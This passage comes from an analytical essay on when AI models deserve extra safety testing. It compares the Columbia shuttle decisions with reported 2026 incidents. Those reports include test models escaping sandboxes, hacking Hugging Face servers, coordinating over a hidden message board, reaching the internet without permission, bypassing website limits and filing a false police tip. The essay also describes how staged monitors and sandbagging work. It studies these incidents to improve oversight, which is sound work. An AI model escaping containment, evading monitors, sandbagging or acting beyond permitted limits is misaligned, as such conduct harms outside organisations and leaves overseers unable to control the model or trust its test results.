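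On January 24 the team told Don McCormack, who managed the mission's engineering support, that its analysis had not shown a danger to the flight but that many uncertainties remained. So many engineers came that some stood in the hallway. An hour later McCormack summarised the findings for Ham's team without the charts. He mentioned "a lot of uncertainty", but nobody asked a technical question, and Ham concluded that the only problem was repairing tiles after landing. The official minutes omitted the foam strike.

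Three days later an engineering manager asked Rocha and several colleagues whether they all agreed that there was no danger to the flight, and they all did. They also knew, though the poll did not capture it, that the Debris Assessment Team and most structural engineers at Johnson Space Center still wanted images. The engineers had given up asking, but they still believed that NASA should look, even though they thought the shuttle was probably safe.

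The worried engineers were also partly wrong about where the danger lay. Most of them concentrated on tiles and on the door covering the landing gear. Two arranged after-hours simulations of a landing with two flat tyres, then shared the encouraging results more widely than the worst one. Rocha listed the carbon panels among the critical places, but few people pursued that possibility. Pictures of the whole wing would have been useful partly because nobody would have had to guess the right spot, whereas a simulated landing could test only the danger its designers had imagined.

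### Having to prove a need

United Space Alliance told the team's other co-chair, Pam Madera, that NASA would seek images only if there was a "mandatory need". When investigators later asked team members what that meant, most shrugged. They thought the need was obvious, because the damage depended on exactly where the foam had hit and they couldn't tell where without pictures. But they couldn't prove that the damage was dangerous, so they decided that their need was not "mandatory".

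The board called this a reversal of the burden of proof. NASA normally required engineers to show that a flight was safe, but now they had to show that it was unsafe, which they could not do without the images.

Ham could reasonably have asked the engineers to explain their request. Managers can't approve everything, and a request with no stated purpose is hard to weigh against the rest of a mission. The team had a purpose and could have explained it in a sentence, but the rule required proof of danger rather than a reason to look.

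Such a rule defeats the point of testing, because testing a model is justified at a much lower probability of danger than holding it back. If the reviewer in the invented case first had to prove the model was dangerous, the committee would approve the test only when it already had enough evidence to hold the model back without testing it.

### If nothing could be done

Ham gave another reason for not looking. "I don't think there is much we can do," she told her team on January 21, and according to notes from the next day, she said the same about anything the images might show. If she had been right, the images would have been useless for this flight, because they could not have changed any decision. Her argument is valid, but it is sound only if there really was little NASA could do.

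Nobody had checked this. At that meeting, McCormack mentioned that engineers planned to work out what could be done about any damage, but managers did not wait for an answer. The engineers found that Columbia could not avoid much of the heat by flying a different route home, so the remaining options were rescue and repair.

The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that a rescue or repair might have brought the crew home. Technicians were already preparing Atlantis for a launch on March 1, and by working around the clock they might have had it ready by February 10. Columbia's crew could have made their supplies last until about February 15, when the canisters that remove carbon dioxide from the air would have run out. NASA engineers who studied the rescue for the board thought it challenging but feasible if NASA had discovered the damage early and nothing had gone wrong in preparing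 Atlantis. Astronauts could instead have tried a repair by stuffing the hole with metal and bags of water that would freeze, but the engineers rated this as high risk.

A poor chance of rescue reduces the value of images without destroying it. Suppose *p* is the probability of fatal damage, *s* the chance that the images reveal it, *r* the chance that NASA could then save the crew, *L* the harm of losing them and *K* the cost of taking the images. Leaving false alarms aside, the images are worth taking when:

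*psrL* > *K*

Taking images would have interrupted experiments for a few hours. If that was a thousandth as bad as losing the crew, and the images had a 50% chance of revealing fatal damage and the crew then had a one-in-four chance of rescue, the images were worth taking if the probability of such damage was above 0.8%. With a one-in-20 chance of rescue, the threshold would be 4%. The images would be worthless to the crew only if rescue and repair were both impossible. Even then, they might have helped NASA decide whether to launch the next shuttle, a question that greatly interested Ham.

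Ham and others also doubted that the images would be good enough. They said the damaged area might be very small and that earlier pictures of shuttles in orbit had not been sharp. This was a better objection than the claim that nothing could be done, and outsiders still can't settle it because the abilities of military cameras are secret. But the board found no evidence that anyone tried to find out how good the pictures would be, how hard they would be to get or what they would cost. Nobody in the mission's chain of command had the security clearance to know what the military could do. As for the size of the damage, a piece of foam that investigators fired at a wing panel in July 2003 made a hole about 16 inches across.

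Pictures too blurred to show a hole could have done harm, because managers who already thought the shuttle was safe might have treated them as proof. A false alarm could have led NASA to launch a rescue, putting another crew at risk on a shuttle whose tank could also shed foam. But if the pictures were unclear, two of Columbia's astronauts could have gone outside to look at the wing before NASA decided whether to launch Atlantis.

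### The earlier signals at OpenAI

In July 2026, several OpenAI models escaped their isolated computers during tests of their ability to find and exploit software weaknesses. They broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* reports that the models ran their own code on 41 Hugging Face servers and downloaded four private code repositories. The most serious activity took place between July 11 and July 13.

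The warning signs went back about six weeks. In late May, an internal team at OpenAI saw a model using an improvised message board, which let models communicate when they were meant to work separately. The team also saw models reach the internet without permission. On June 27, a security tool raised an alert, and the staff who responded traced it to models using the message board to move through the company's network. They decided the evaluation didn't need to stop.

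On July 4 the models' activity caused an outage in a shared software service, and the next day OpenAI opened a security incident. The security team removed exposed passwords, closed one known weakness and rebuilt the service. The evaluations then resumed. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the leaders handling the July incident did not know about the message board or understand what the communication between models meant. Yet other staff had traced an alert to that board eight days earlier. The July team seems to have repaired the service without the information that would have made it ask why the service broke.

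OpenAI did not detect the attack until July 19, after another internal alert. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI had contacted Hugging Face two days earlier as a customer to ask whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data. It then discovered that its own models were responsible.

Two employees had also warned OpenAI's executives months before the breach that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing, according to a New York Times story carried by Business Standard. The executives replied that the tests had to move as quickly as possible to release the models on time (The Straits Times, *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security*, 2026).

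This warning was about a missing safeguard, so the executives could have acted on it without deciding whether the models were dangerous. OpenAI already had monitors that read models' written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. It applied them to many of its largest training runs and to most of its staff's use of coding models, but not to these evaluations.

### What OpenAI said it could have changed

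In August OpenAI estimated that the current version of those monitors would have caught the first relevant activity and alerted the security team more than a day before the models broke into Hugging Face.

That is probably too favourable. While investigating the incident, OpenAI improved a monitor's ability to recognise the kinds of behaviour involved. If the August version included those improvements, it had an advantage that no monitor could have had in July. OpenAI also gave no false-alarm rate. An alert only helps if someone acts on it, and the staff who received the June 27 alert did not.

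OpenAI also found that its models were over 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure in the same evaluation when they ran with the instructions and software that ChatGPT uses. But OpenAI had reduced the safeguards on purpose to find out what the models could do, so restoring them all would have made the evaluation less useful. The lack of monitoring is harder to defend, because monitoring would have interfered with the evaluation much less.

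OpenAI now requires this kind of monitoring for all training and evaluations in which its more capable models use tools. After one of the most severe alerts, the people responding are now expected to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. This reverses the burden of proof at NASA, where engineers had to prove danger before anyone would look. The rule will sometimes stop harmless work, and if false alarms are common, staff may start to dismiss alerts too quickly. It is still sensible for an evaluation, since a short pause does little harm and the work can restart.

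### Costs and authority

Following up would have taken little effort in either case. NASA would have needed to turn the shuttle towards the cameras and interrupt its experiments. OpenAI could have started by reading records it already had, without running a new test or pausing the evaluation. A pause would have delayed the company's findings about its models, but the incident caused much more delay. By late August OpenAI had paused some of its training and put its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold, partly because of the breach. It also reported significant costs and delays to its research.

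The two organisations differed more in who could have ordered a closer look. At NASA, the engineers who suspected damage could not order images, and the people who could did not ask the engineers what they needed. Rocha wrote an angry e-mail calling the refusal to get images "bordering on irresponsible", but never sent it because he did not want to bypass the chain of command. The safety staff could have pursued his request independently of the shuttle's managers, but they deferred to the managers.

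At OpenAI, by contrast, the on-call staff apparently could have stopped the evaluation on June 27. But neither they nor the July leaders had a full picture, because different teams had seen different signs. No panel of experts at OpenAI had studied the signs and agreed that the risk was low, so the case is weaker evidence than Columbia about how to treat expert agreement. It is better evidence that someone needs to gather scattered warnings in one place. OpenAI has since promised clearer rules for when staff must report a concern, which teams must respond and who can stop or restart a run.

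### Hindsight

People who know how something turned out tend to think it was more predictable than it was, which psychologists call hindsight bias. In 1975 Baruch Fischhoff had people read about a little-known war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal. He told some groups how it ended, giving each a different ending. These groups rated the ending they had heard as more likely than people who had heard none did, even when he asked them to answer as if they didn't know it.

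The Columbia investigators nearly made a similar mistake. Five of the seven known losses of foam from that part of the tank had occurred on Columbia's flights, and the investigators at first thought NASA had missed an obvious pattern. Then they realised that losses on Columbia were more likely to be seen, because cameras had captured that part of the tank on 26 of its 28 flights but only 14 of Discovery's 30. If losses were equally likely on every flight, Columbia would account for at least five of the seven about 1% of the time. Counting only the photographed flights raises this to about 6%, so the pattern is still a little surprising but a much weaker warning.

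Some accounts of OpenAI's signals also make stronger claims than others. The company's full technical report says that some of the signals "could have triggered an earlier response", while its blog post says "should have". The blog post *OpenAI offers straight laced postmortem* points out this difference. The headline of The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* goes further. An earlier response might have prevented the breach, but it might also have been another repair like the one in July. OpenAI asked its outside investigators to concentrate on July 7 to 13, so what the public knows about the earlier signals comes largely from the company and is hard for outsiders to check.

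A fair judgment of the June 27 decision requires knowing how many similar alerts turned out to be harmless. Suppose OpenAI's staff get 500 harmless alerts for every one that precedes a serious breach. They would then be right to expect any given alert to be harmless. But if a breach does as much damage as losing 5,000 days of staff time, and investigating the alert has a 50% chance of preventing it, spending up to five days on each alert would still be worthwhile. With 50,000 harmless alerts for every breach, the limit would be about 24 minutes per alert. OpenAI has not published the number of harmless alerts, so it is hard to say whether its staff should have stopped the evaluation that day.

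The late-May observation is easier to judge. The models were using the internet although OpenAI had forbidden it. This was enough to show that the test environment was not working as intended and that someone should find out why before running more tests in it, even if nobody could foresee an attack on another company.

The case for photographing Columbia also doesn't depend on knowing that the wing was damaged. The engineers asked for the images at the time, gave a good reason and had no similar strike to compare this one with. Foam had come off that part of the tank on about one in ten of the flights with good enough photographs to check, so even photographing the shuttle after every such loss would have interrupted few missions.

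## What testing costs and how much may be required

The committee has estimated the cost of its three-week test at 1 unit, or a million dollars, for staff time and delay. Because the test is worth 4.89 units, it would still be worth running if it cost almost five times as much. But testing an advanced model has costs that are easy to leave out of the estimate, and some of them fall on people outside the company.

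### Money and computing

The best models now do so well on routine cybersecurity tests that testers need harder ones. In Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*, Chris Canal, who runs the evaluation company EquiStamp, describes a request for a "hard mode" version of a popular test, in which a model would have to exploit serious flaws that nobody has published. To build it responsibly, Canal would have to buy information about such flaws, called zero-days, for $50,000 to $100,000 each, competing with Russia and North Korea. At those prices, a test worth 4.89 units would stop being worthwhile once it needed somewhere between 49 and 98 zero-days, even before computing costs.

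Supervising a test also takes computing. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that the company's new monitors add roughly 20% to the cost of running the models they watch, though this varies widely. On a test that uses $1 million of computing, the monitors would add $200,000. If an escaped model would do $50 million of damage, the monitors would pay for themselves by making an escape 0.4 percentage points less likely.

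### Delay

OpenAI's pause in September 2026 gives some idea of how disruptive a delay can be. The company stopped training and evaluating its most capable models on September 20 and restarted on October 1. KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access* attributes the pause to a research model that had exploited a misconfiguration to get limited internet access. KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* notes that this was the company's second pause in three months. In August, OpenAI had disclosed a two-week halt to reinforcement learning on the models it meant to release next.

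The September pause lasted about half as long as the reviewer's test would, but it stopped far more work, because the reviewer wants to delay only one release and the company could keep training other models. If the testers' pay and computing come to half a unit, the test is worth running if the delay loses less than about $209,000 a day. A company could easily lose more than that by delaying a flagship product, but a dangerous flagship model could also harm more customers. If the possible loss and the cost of holding the model back were both ten times larger, the committee could accept a delay that lost up to about $2.3 million a day.

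Testing can also delay safety improvements. If the current model gives 100 harmful answers a day and the new one would give 40, delaying the release by three weeks for testing would mean 1,260 more harmful answers. The company could avoid some of these by adding the new safeguards to the old model. OpenAI faced a similar problem after the summer's security changes, when many research jobs had to wait until engineers moved them to safer systems. It moved safety and alignment work first.

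The eleven-day pause in September made OpenAI's systems safer, but OpenAI and outside evaluators still had to keep testing them afterwards. On October 22, three weeks after training resumed, METR and another evaluator, Redwood Research, said they had found several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal systems. OpenAI's own models had also been attacking its defences. The findings in OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* include ways to escape hardened virtual machines (simulated computers meant to contain a program) and new routes to the internet.

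### Evaluators' time

Some outside testers told Axios that they used to get weeks to study a model before its release and now get days. They often share a single connection to the model with other testers and soon reach its usage limits.

When evaluators are this scarce, a test must also be weighed against the other work they would have done. Suppose one team could run either the reviewer's test, worth 4.89 units, or a test of another company's model, worth 8. If both cost the same, choosing the reviewer's test loses 3.11 units, even though its benefits exceed its costs. A committee inside one company is unlikely to notice this loss, but a regulator who sees requests from several companies is better placed to send evaluators where they are most useful.

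Companies cause part of the shortage themselves. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios that testing periods are short and access is limited because companies let testers in voluntarily: "you have to stay on their good side." A company that restricts testers' use of a model can't fairly complain that they work slowly. Companies can also move their own staff. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that Anthropic reassigned about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy after its summer incidents, and that each team had to meet security criteria before going back. This shows how many people a large company can free at short notice, though product engineers would need more than a week to become good alignment auditors.

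### Leaks and worn-out tests

An interpretability audit requires access to a model's internals, and each person with that access is another potential target for thieves. Suppose an audit adds 0.1 percentage points to the chance that someone steals the model's weights, and a theft would do 1,000 units of harm. The added risk amounts to one unit of expected harm, which raises the audit's total burden from one unit to two. To limit such risks, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* provides for a secure environment on the company's premises and disclosure periods before publication.

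An overseer should also ask whether the testers need the access. The best tool in Sheshadri and colleagues' experiments used only conversation with the models, so a company could reasonably ask why conversation would not be enough.

Test materials can leak too. Canal's harder test would be a collection of secret ways to break into real software, and anyone who stole it could use it without an AI model.

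Other tests lose their value once developers train on them. Amin Karbasi, chief AI scientist at the networking company Cisco, told Axios that if every model scores 95% on a test, companies may be training on it. The models may also have improved. Either way, the test no longer distinguishes between the models. Cisco built a private test for its own security models.

This kind of training makes a test of harmful behaviour less useful, because a dangerous model can learn to pass it. If training cut the sensitivity of the committee's test from 60% to 30%, the test would be worth 1.95 units to the next committee instead of 4.89. Evaluators can slow this loss by keeping some questions secret and saving them for the most important decisions.

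### False alarms

At the committee's prior probability of 1%, 495 of every 555 alarms are false. People who see that many false alarms may start dismissing alarms without looking into them. If staff ignored half of all alarms, true and false alike, the test would be worth only about 2.4 units. That still exceeds its price, but staff might start ignoring alarms from other tests too. If they ignored half the alarms from ten tests of this quality, about 24 units would be lost. An overseer who adds a test with many false alarms should count some of that loss against the test.

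OpenAI monitors in stages to limit how many false alarms reach people. Simple detectors check the model's internal activity continuously and pass anything suspicious to more thorough automated investigators, which use more computing. If each of two stages wrongly flagged 5% of harmless cases, and their errors were independent, people would see one harmless case in 400. But if each stage caught 60% of real dangers, only 36% of those dangers would reach a person. The first stage therefore has to catch nearly every real danger, even if it raises many false alarms.

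Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a detector for when a model seems to be trying to escape a test. It blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person before anyone has to make a decision. A false alarm usually wastes one task, a small loss when the test can be run again.

### When the test does the damage

In July 2026, models that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, and other developers have had similar accidents. Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts and found four incidents in which models had reached the open internet, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*. In one, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded malicious code to PyPI, a public library of software. In another, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company's website in four runs. Claude's instructions described a simulation with no internet access,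 but the system was misconfigured. One outside partner had built all four evaluations.

Meta also disclosed that one of its models had broken into another organisation's system, and blamed a misconfiguration by an independent testing company, according to the Office of Rep. Lieu's *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026). The AI Security Institute, a government tester, recorded 19 unsanctioned actions by Anthropic's and OpenAI's models during its cyber tests, including attempts to create fake online identities, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026).

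In October, Anthropic reported more incidents in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*. Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some run by American government agencies, both in evaluations and while staff used it for their own work. Southern (2026), in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*, describes how it submitted real forms and worked around limits that websites had set. In most cases, Claude got around a restriction instead of stopping. One smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, sent a false tip about unsolved murders to a Philadelphia police website in July. According to Fortune's October 2026 article *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip...*, the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting this "unacceptable".

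Anthropic judged the overall impact to be minimal, but it suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. OpenAI has also moved its frontier training and evaluation offline. Working offline prevents this kind of accident, but it makes tests less realistic, and a model may more easily recognise an imitation website as a test. This would affect a test of how a model treats strangers' websites much more than the reviewer's test, which would lose little realism because a model can write software without the live internet.

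Accidents can also be expensive to clear up. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) gives experts' estimate that investigating the July incident took $4 million to $15 million of computing. The committee's test is worth 3.89 units after its price, so if an accident during the test would do 100 units of damage, the test is worth running if the chance of an accident is below 3.9%. Testers can control much of that chance, since many of the known accidents began with a configuration mistake that someone could have checked for.

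### Suitable, necessary and balanced

A committee inside a company can weigh these costs however it likes, but a European regulator must follow the principle of proportionality, which requires a measure to be suitable, necessary and not excessive for its aim. Mougan, Morlock and colleagues (2026) worked out what this could mean for AI tests in *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations*. Several of them work at the EU's AI Office, which held the workshops that led to the paper, but they wrote in a personal capacity.

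An evaluation is suitable if it provides enough information about the risk. Mougan and colleagues suggest judging this by whether it is realistic, sensitive, specific to the risk and scientifically rigorous. By "sensitive" they mean able to detect meaningful changes in a model's performance, which is broader than being likely to raise an alarm about a dangerous model. A test that every model passes, or that every model fails, is not sensitive in this sense.

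An evaluation is necessary if no other evaluation provides at least as much information with less burden. The burden includes money, staff time, computing and intrusion, such as access to sensitive parts of a model or interruptions to its use. If a regulator could learn as much by testing a model's responses as by examining its weights, the regulator could not demand the weights.

The burden of testing must not clearly outweigh its benefit. The regulator should consider how likely and severe the harm is, how certain those estimates are, and how large the company is. It can also consider how much of the burden the company caused, which would count against a company that restricts testers' access and then objects to how long they take. European courts leave regulators some discretion in complex technical judgements like these.

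This standard allows a regulator to require more testing than the committee's arithmetic would. The committee should refuse a test that is worth 0.9 units and has a price of 1, but a regulator could probably still require it, because its burden does not clearly outweigh its benefit. Mougan and colleagues also measure benefit by how much an evaluation reveals about a risk, whereas the value of information depends on whether the result would change a decision. An alarm can be informative without changing the decision, as at a prior of 0.1%, so a regulator should also ask what it would do after an alarm.

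### A cheap test first

To show how this would work, Mougan and colleagues consider someone who uses an AI model to find and exploit unknown flaws in open-source software, whose code anyone can read. They compare three ways to test for this danger:

| Evaluation | What the model has to do | Burden |
|---|---|---|
| HonestCyberEval | Exploit planted flaws after seeing the vulnerable code | Low: self-contained and cheap to run |
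| BountyBench | Do a wider range of tasks under conditions closer to an expert's | Higher: several systems to set up |
| CyberGym | Find and exploit a larger and more varied set of flaws | Apparently the highest |

Each of these evaluations provides some information that the others could not provide for less, so each can pass the necessity test. Mougan and colleagues suggest that the regulator start with HonestCyberEval, which shows the model the vulnerable code. A model that clearly fails even with this help is unlikely to succeed in the real world, where nobody points out the flaw. Success is only a weak sign of danger, because the evaluation is much easier than a real attack. If a model succeeds or other signs of risk appear, the regulator can require BountyBench or even CyberGym.

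Suppose the committee first gives every model a cheap test, costing 0.1 units, at which 95% of dangerous models and half of harmless ones succeed. It then runs its usual test, at 1 unit, only on the models that succeed. On the committee's figures, if the two tests' errors are independent, this plan is worth 4.49 units after costs, compared with 3.89 for running the usual test on every model. It saves money and spares half of the harmless models a test that might raise a false alarm. But if the cheap test wrongly cleared more than about 15% of dangerous models, the committee would do better to run the usual test on every model.

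Cheap tests are therefore much better at showing that a model can't do something than that it won't. The model in the invented case can plant a weakness in code, so the committee could not learn from an easy coding test whether it is inclined to. The company's short tests would not help much either if the problem appears only on long jobs. Even a test of ability can mislead if the model is sandbagging. Taylor and colleagues restored a sandbagging model's performance by training it on one correct answer, so testers could do this before accepting a failure as real.

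### No agreed measure of information

Mougan and colleagues leave open the hardest part of the problem, which is how to measure the information an evaluation provides. Without an agreed measure, nobody can say exactly when two evaluations are equally informative or when one is too burdensome. For example, one evaluation may be more realistic while another covers more flaws. Mougan and colleagues want researchers to develop a set of measures and to publish the burden of their tests alongside the results. Even with these, they expect the final choice to require a "scientifically grounded normative judgment".

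Testers could already run each evaluation on both faulty models and harmless ones and publish the likelihood ratios. A regulator could then compare two tests for the same danger, but comparing a good test for one danger with a mediocre test for another would also require knowing how bad each danger is.

The gap matters most when a company calls a test excessive and the regulator answers that it is not yet confident enough about the risk. Mougan and colleagues give the regulator's answer considerable weight because EU law also contains the precautionary principle. But without a measure of information, a regulator could use that answer to justify any number of tests. The answer would be harder to abuse if the regulator had to say beforehand which result would make it confident enough to stop requiring tests.

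### Rivals who keep going

Developers often argue that testing slows careful companies while their rivals continue, leaving the least careful company in the lead. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped a commitment to pause training if its models became too powerful for it to control. It reasoned that the world could become less safe if one developer paused while others continued with weaker protections, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). OpenAI had already said in April 2025 that it might adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, though it would not do so lightly, according to *OpenAI says it may adjust its safety requirements* (2025).

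The argument has some force. In August 2026 OpenAI disclosed its first pause, just after Anthropic had said that it would not need one if it followed its own safeguards. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) pointed out that this could put the two companies on different release schedules while both were preparing to go public. But within three weeks Anthropic disclosed that it had paused some of its own training (Nolan, *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, 2026), so OpenAI's disadvantage was smaller than it first looked. Both companies had had security incidents, though, so their pauses don't show that a rival will usually slow down too.

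The disadvantage depends on how many customers leave. Suppose customers who tire of waiting switch permanently to a rival whose untested model has a 2% chance of being dangerous, compared with 1% for the committee's model. Assume also that the harm is proportional to the number of customers. The test would then do more harm than good only if more than about 26% of customers switched. Three weeks of testing will rarely drive away that many, but a year's pause might. The competition argument is therefore much stronger against a long halt by one company than against a single test.

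Requiring every company to test would reduce the disadvantage further. Suppose two companies can each run a test for 1 unit, and each test is worth 2 units to each company because it protects the whole industry from scandal. A company that tests alone also loses 3 units of sales to its rival. Whatever the rival does, each company is 2 units better off skipping its test. If both skip, neither gains anything, but if a regulator makes both test, each gains 3 units.

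OpenAI now makes a similar case. In late November 2026 it proposed that developers agree on limits to AI capability and show that their safeguards are adequate before passing each one. It said that its own pause had put it at a competitive disadvantage and that a company holding back alone can fall behind its rivals (*OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI*, 2026). The proposal did not settle where the first limit would be or how a company would show that it was ready to pass it. Anthropic has also called for coordinated pacing, provided it is lawful and outsiders can verify it. Both conditions matter because competition law restricts agreements between rivals, and a company that secretly broke such an agreement would gain an advantage over those that kept it.

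Common requirements don't help users who are waiting for a better model, and a company outside the rules can still move ahead. A test with a fixed price also burdens a small company more than a large one, which is one reason Mougan and colleagues would take a company's size into account. But if a regulator excuses small companies from expensive tests, the requirement is no longer the same for everyone, and a small company's model can be just as dangerous.

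Companies under the same rule may not face equally demanding tests. If the rule requires only "a cyber evaluation", one company could run HonestCyberEval while its rival runs CyberGym. Both would comply, but the company that ran the more demanding test would still be at a disadvantage. To prevent this, the regulator has to specify how informative the test must be, and it can't do that well until researchers agree on how to measure informativeness.

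## How to justify a minority suspicion

European regulators have to justify the tests they demand, and it is fair to ask the same of a reviewer who wants more testing. In the hypothetical case, nine experts think the model is safe, and the reviewer also thinks it is probably fine. If the committee made the reviewer prove the danger first, it would repeat NASA's treatment of the Columbia engineers, but if it asked for no justification, it would have to test for anything that worried anyone.

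### Believing and checking

The philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce thought researchers should choose what to investigate by asking how best to spend limited money, time and effort. He called this the economy of research, and *Peirce and the Economy of Research* (Rescher, 1976) explains that it was central to his account of scientific method. Peirce advised running a test early if it needed few resources, even when the hypothesis was barely believable, because that would at least get the hypothesis out of the way.

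Suppose an engineer is looking for the cause of a fault. There is a 60% chance that it is in the software, which takes ten days to check, and a 20% chance that it is a loose cable, which takes one day. Checking the software first, and then the cable if necessary, takes 10.4 days on average, while starting with the cable takes 9. The engineer should therefore check the cable first, even while believing that the fault is probably in the software.

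In 1977 the philosopher Larry Laudan distinguished accepting a theory from pursuing it. Accepting a theory means treating it "as if it were true", for instance when building a bridge. A scientist can reasonably pursue a theory, working on it to see how well it does, without accepting it. Fischer's *The Pursuitworthiness of Experiments* applies the distinction to experiments, including proposals for future particle colliders.

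Laudan thought a theory was worth pursuing if it had recently been solving problems quickly, but a suspicion about one new model has no such record. Peirce's approach fits better. Nyrup's *Hypothesis Generation and Pursuit in Scientific Reasoning* develops it into decision-theoretic models for judging a hypothesis by the likely consequences of pursuing it. Applied to the committee's own figures, this approach justifies holding the model back only if the probability of danger is above 2%, but it justifies a one-unit test if the probability is above about 0.34%. The reviewer therefore has to defend the test, but doesn't have to believe that the model is dangerous.

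### Five requirements

Philosophers have not settled on criteria for what deserves pursuit, and according to *Rationally warranted promise*, explicit discussion of how to judge such criteria is rare. For an overseer, five requirements follow fairly directly from what makes a test valuable. Someone who asks for a test against the majority's advice should:

1. Name a mechanism that the majority has not addressed.
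2. Predict something that the majority does not.
3. Propose a test that would show it.
4. Keep the cost in proportion.
5. Say in advance which result would end the matter.

A suspicion is stronger if it names a mechanism that the experts haven't properly examined, because their low estimate already accounts for the dangers they considered. If they examined the reviewer's worry carefully and rejected it, repeating it adds nothing. But experts can consider a danger without examining it well. NASA's engineers assessed the foam damage with a formula calibrated on pieces hundreds of times smaller than the one that hit the shuttle, so the people who wanted pictures were right to regard the question as open. An unexplained observation can also justify a suspicion without a mechanism. OpenAI's staff saw models reaching the internet without permission, and they didn't need a theory of why before someone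 looked into it. Even a mistaken mechanism can justify checking. McCone misunderstood what the anti-aircraft missiles in Cuba were for, but he was right to want photographs.

The reviewer has to predict what a test would find if the danger were real. The reviewer and the nine experts may all expect a clean result, because the reviewer also thinks the danger is unlikely. They disagree about how to interpret an alarm, or about whether a dangerous model would behave differently on long tasks. If both sides would expect the same results from a dangerous model as from a safe one, the test can't help them decide which kind they have.

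It would be unfair to demand a finished test from the dissenter when the overseer controls the model, the computing and the people who know how to use them. The space shuttle Columbia engineers lacked the clearance to know what military cameras could do, so they could not have specified one, but they could say that they needed to see where the foam had hit. It seems enough for a dissenter to describe the observation that would matter and for the overseer to help find a way to make it.

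To keep the testing proportionate, it often makes sense to start with part of it. If the reviewer needs 92 long jobs for a sensitivity of 60%, a first week with 31 jobs has a sensitivity of about 27%. If false alarms fall in the same proportion, that week is worth about 2.3 units, almost half the value of the full three weeks, with roughly a third of the jobs. The committee could order one week and then decide whether to continue.

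The reviewer should say in advance what result would settle the matter, to protect the committee from endless requests, and the committee should say what it would do after an alarming result. Such promises are easily broken. In his commentary on Anthropic's August risk report, Mowshowitz expects any leading company to rewrite a threshold, or find some way round it, if a model crosses it in a way that seems harmless. He accepts that a company may relax its rules on good evidence, but wants much stronger evidence when a decision is already pending. The same should apply to a reviewer who thinks of a reason to discount a clean result only after seeing it. The reviewer can fairly reopen the question because of a new observation, but not out of disappointment with the result.

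Some of these requirements are stricter than others. If the proposed test can't distinguish a dangerous model from a safe one, the request fails, however modest it is. But a small test may still be justified when the suspected mechanism is only roughly worked out, especially if something odd has already happened.

### A strong request and a weak one

Suppose the reviewer notices that the company rewarded the model for finishing long jobs, and that the program grading those jobs never tested for security weaknesses. The model might have learned to leave itself a way past access checks to finish later steps faster. Doing this would be of little use on a job that ends within an hour.

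A board member at the same company worries instead that a model this well behaved may be hiding its real aims, and wants to delay the release until researchers can show that it has no hidden goals.

| Requirement | The reviewer | The board member |
|---|---|---|
| Mechanism | Training rewarded finished jobs and ignored security | AI models might deceive people |
| Prediction | Weaknesses cluster where the model returns later in the same job, while honest mistakes are scattered | Good behaviour in every test, as the majority also expects |
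| Test | Long jobs that require the model to return to a locked system | An audit that rules out every hidden goal, which nobody can yet perform |
| Cost | Three weeks, or one week to begin with | A delay with no end date |
| Final result | Two clean tests | None, since good behaviour could be better concealment |

The reviewer's prediction also improves the test. If the people checking the code count only weaknesses that would help the model later in the job, ordinary mistakes will cause fewer false alarms.

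The board member might think danger is far more likely than the reviewer does, perhaps 50%. That would not justify the request, because a test that gives the same results whether or not the model is dangerous can't change an estimate of 50% any more than one of 1%. The higher estimate could be a reason to argue for holding the model back, but then the board member would have to defend the 50%.

The committee should still help the board member improve the request before refusing it. A model that hides its aims from testers might behave differently when it doesn't recognise a test. It would take a few days to replay finished customer jobs and compare the model's behaviour on them with its behaviour in ordinary evaluations. The request becomes reasonable if the board member agrees beforehand to drop it after a stated number of jobs show no difference.

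### When anyone can be suspicious

A common objection is that people can always come up with another suspicion. Twenty people could each describe a mechanism for harm, and twenty tests, each with a 5% false-alarm rate, would raise at least one false alarm on 64% of harmless models.

The total risk has to be divided among all the suspected dangers. If the committee accepts the experts' 1% as the probability that anything is seriously wrong, twenty equally plausible and separate dangers have a probability of only 0.05% each. Even a perfect test for one of them would be worth about 0.49 units, less than its cost of 1 unit. The reviewer therefore has to show why this danger is more likely than the others, and the gap in the model's training is such a reason. One audit that could detect all twenty might be worth ordering even if no single test would be.

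If the committee thinks that each of the twenty suspicions has a 1% probability of being right, and they concern separate, independent dangers, then the probability that at least one is right is about 18%. At that level, it should hold the model back. A long list of good suspicions would be evidence that the model is dangerous, not a reason to ignore them.

The committee could also set aside a fixed amount for minority requests, say 3 units per release, and spend it where the expected benefit per unit is greatest. This would leave some worthwhile tests undone, but it would force people with weak requests to compete with those who have better ones.

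### When suspicion is a way to delay

Some people would ask for a test because they want to delay the release. A rival might want time to catch up, and an employee might oppose the whole project. Demands for more research can also delay measures that protect people. American tobacco companies promised research into smoking and health in 1954 and spent decades presenting the question as unsettled.

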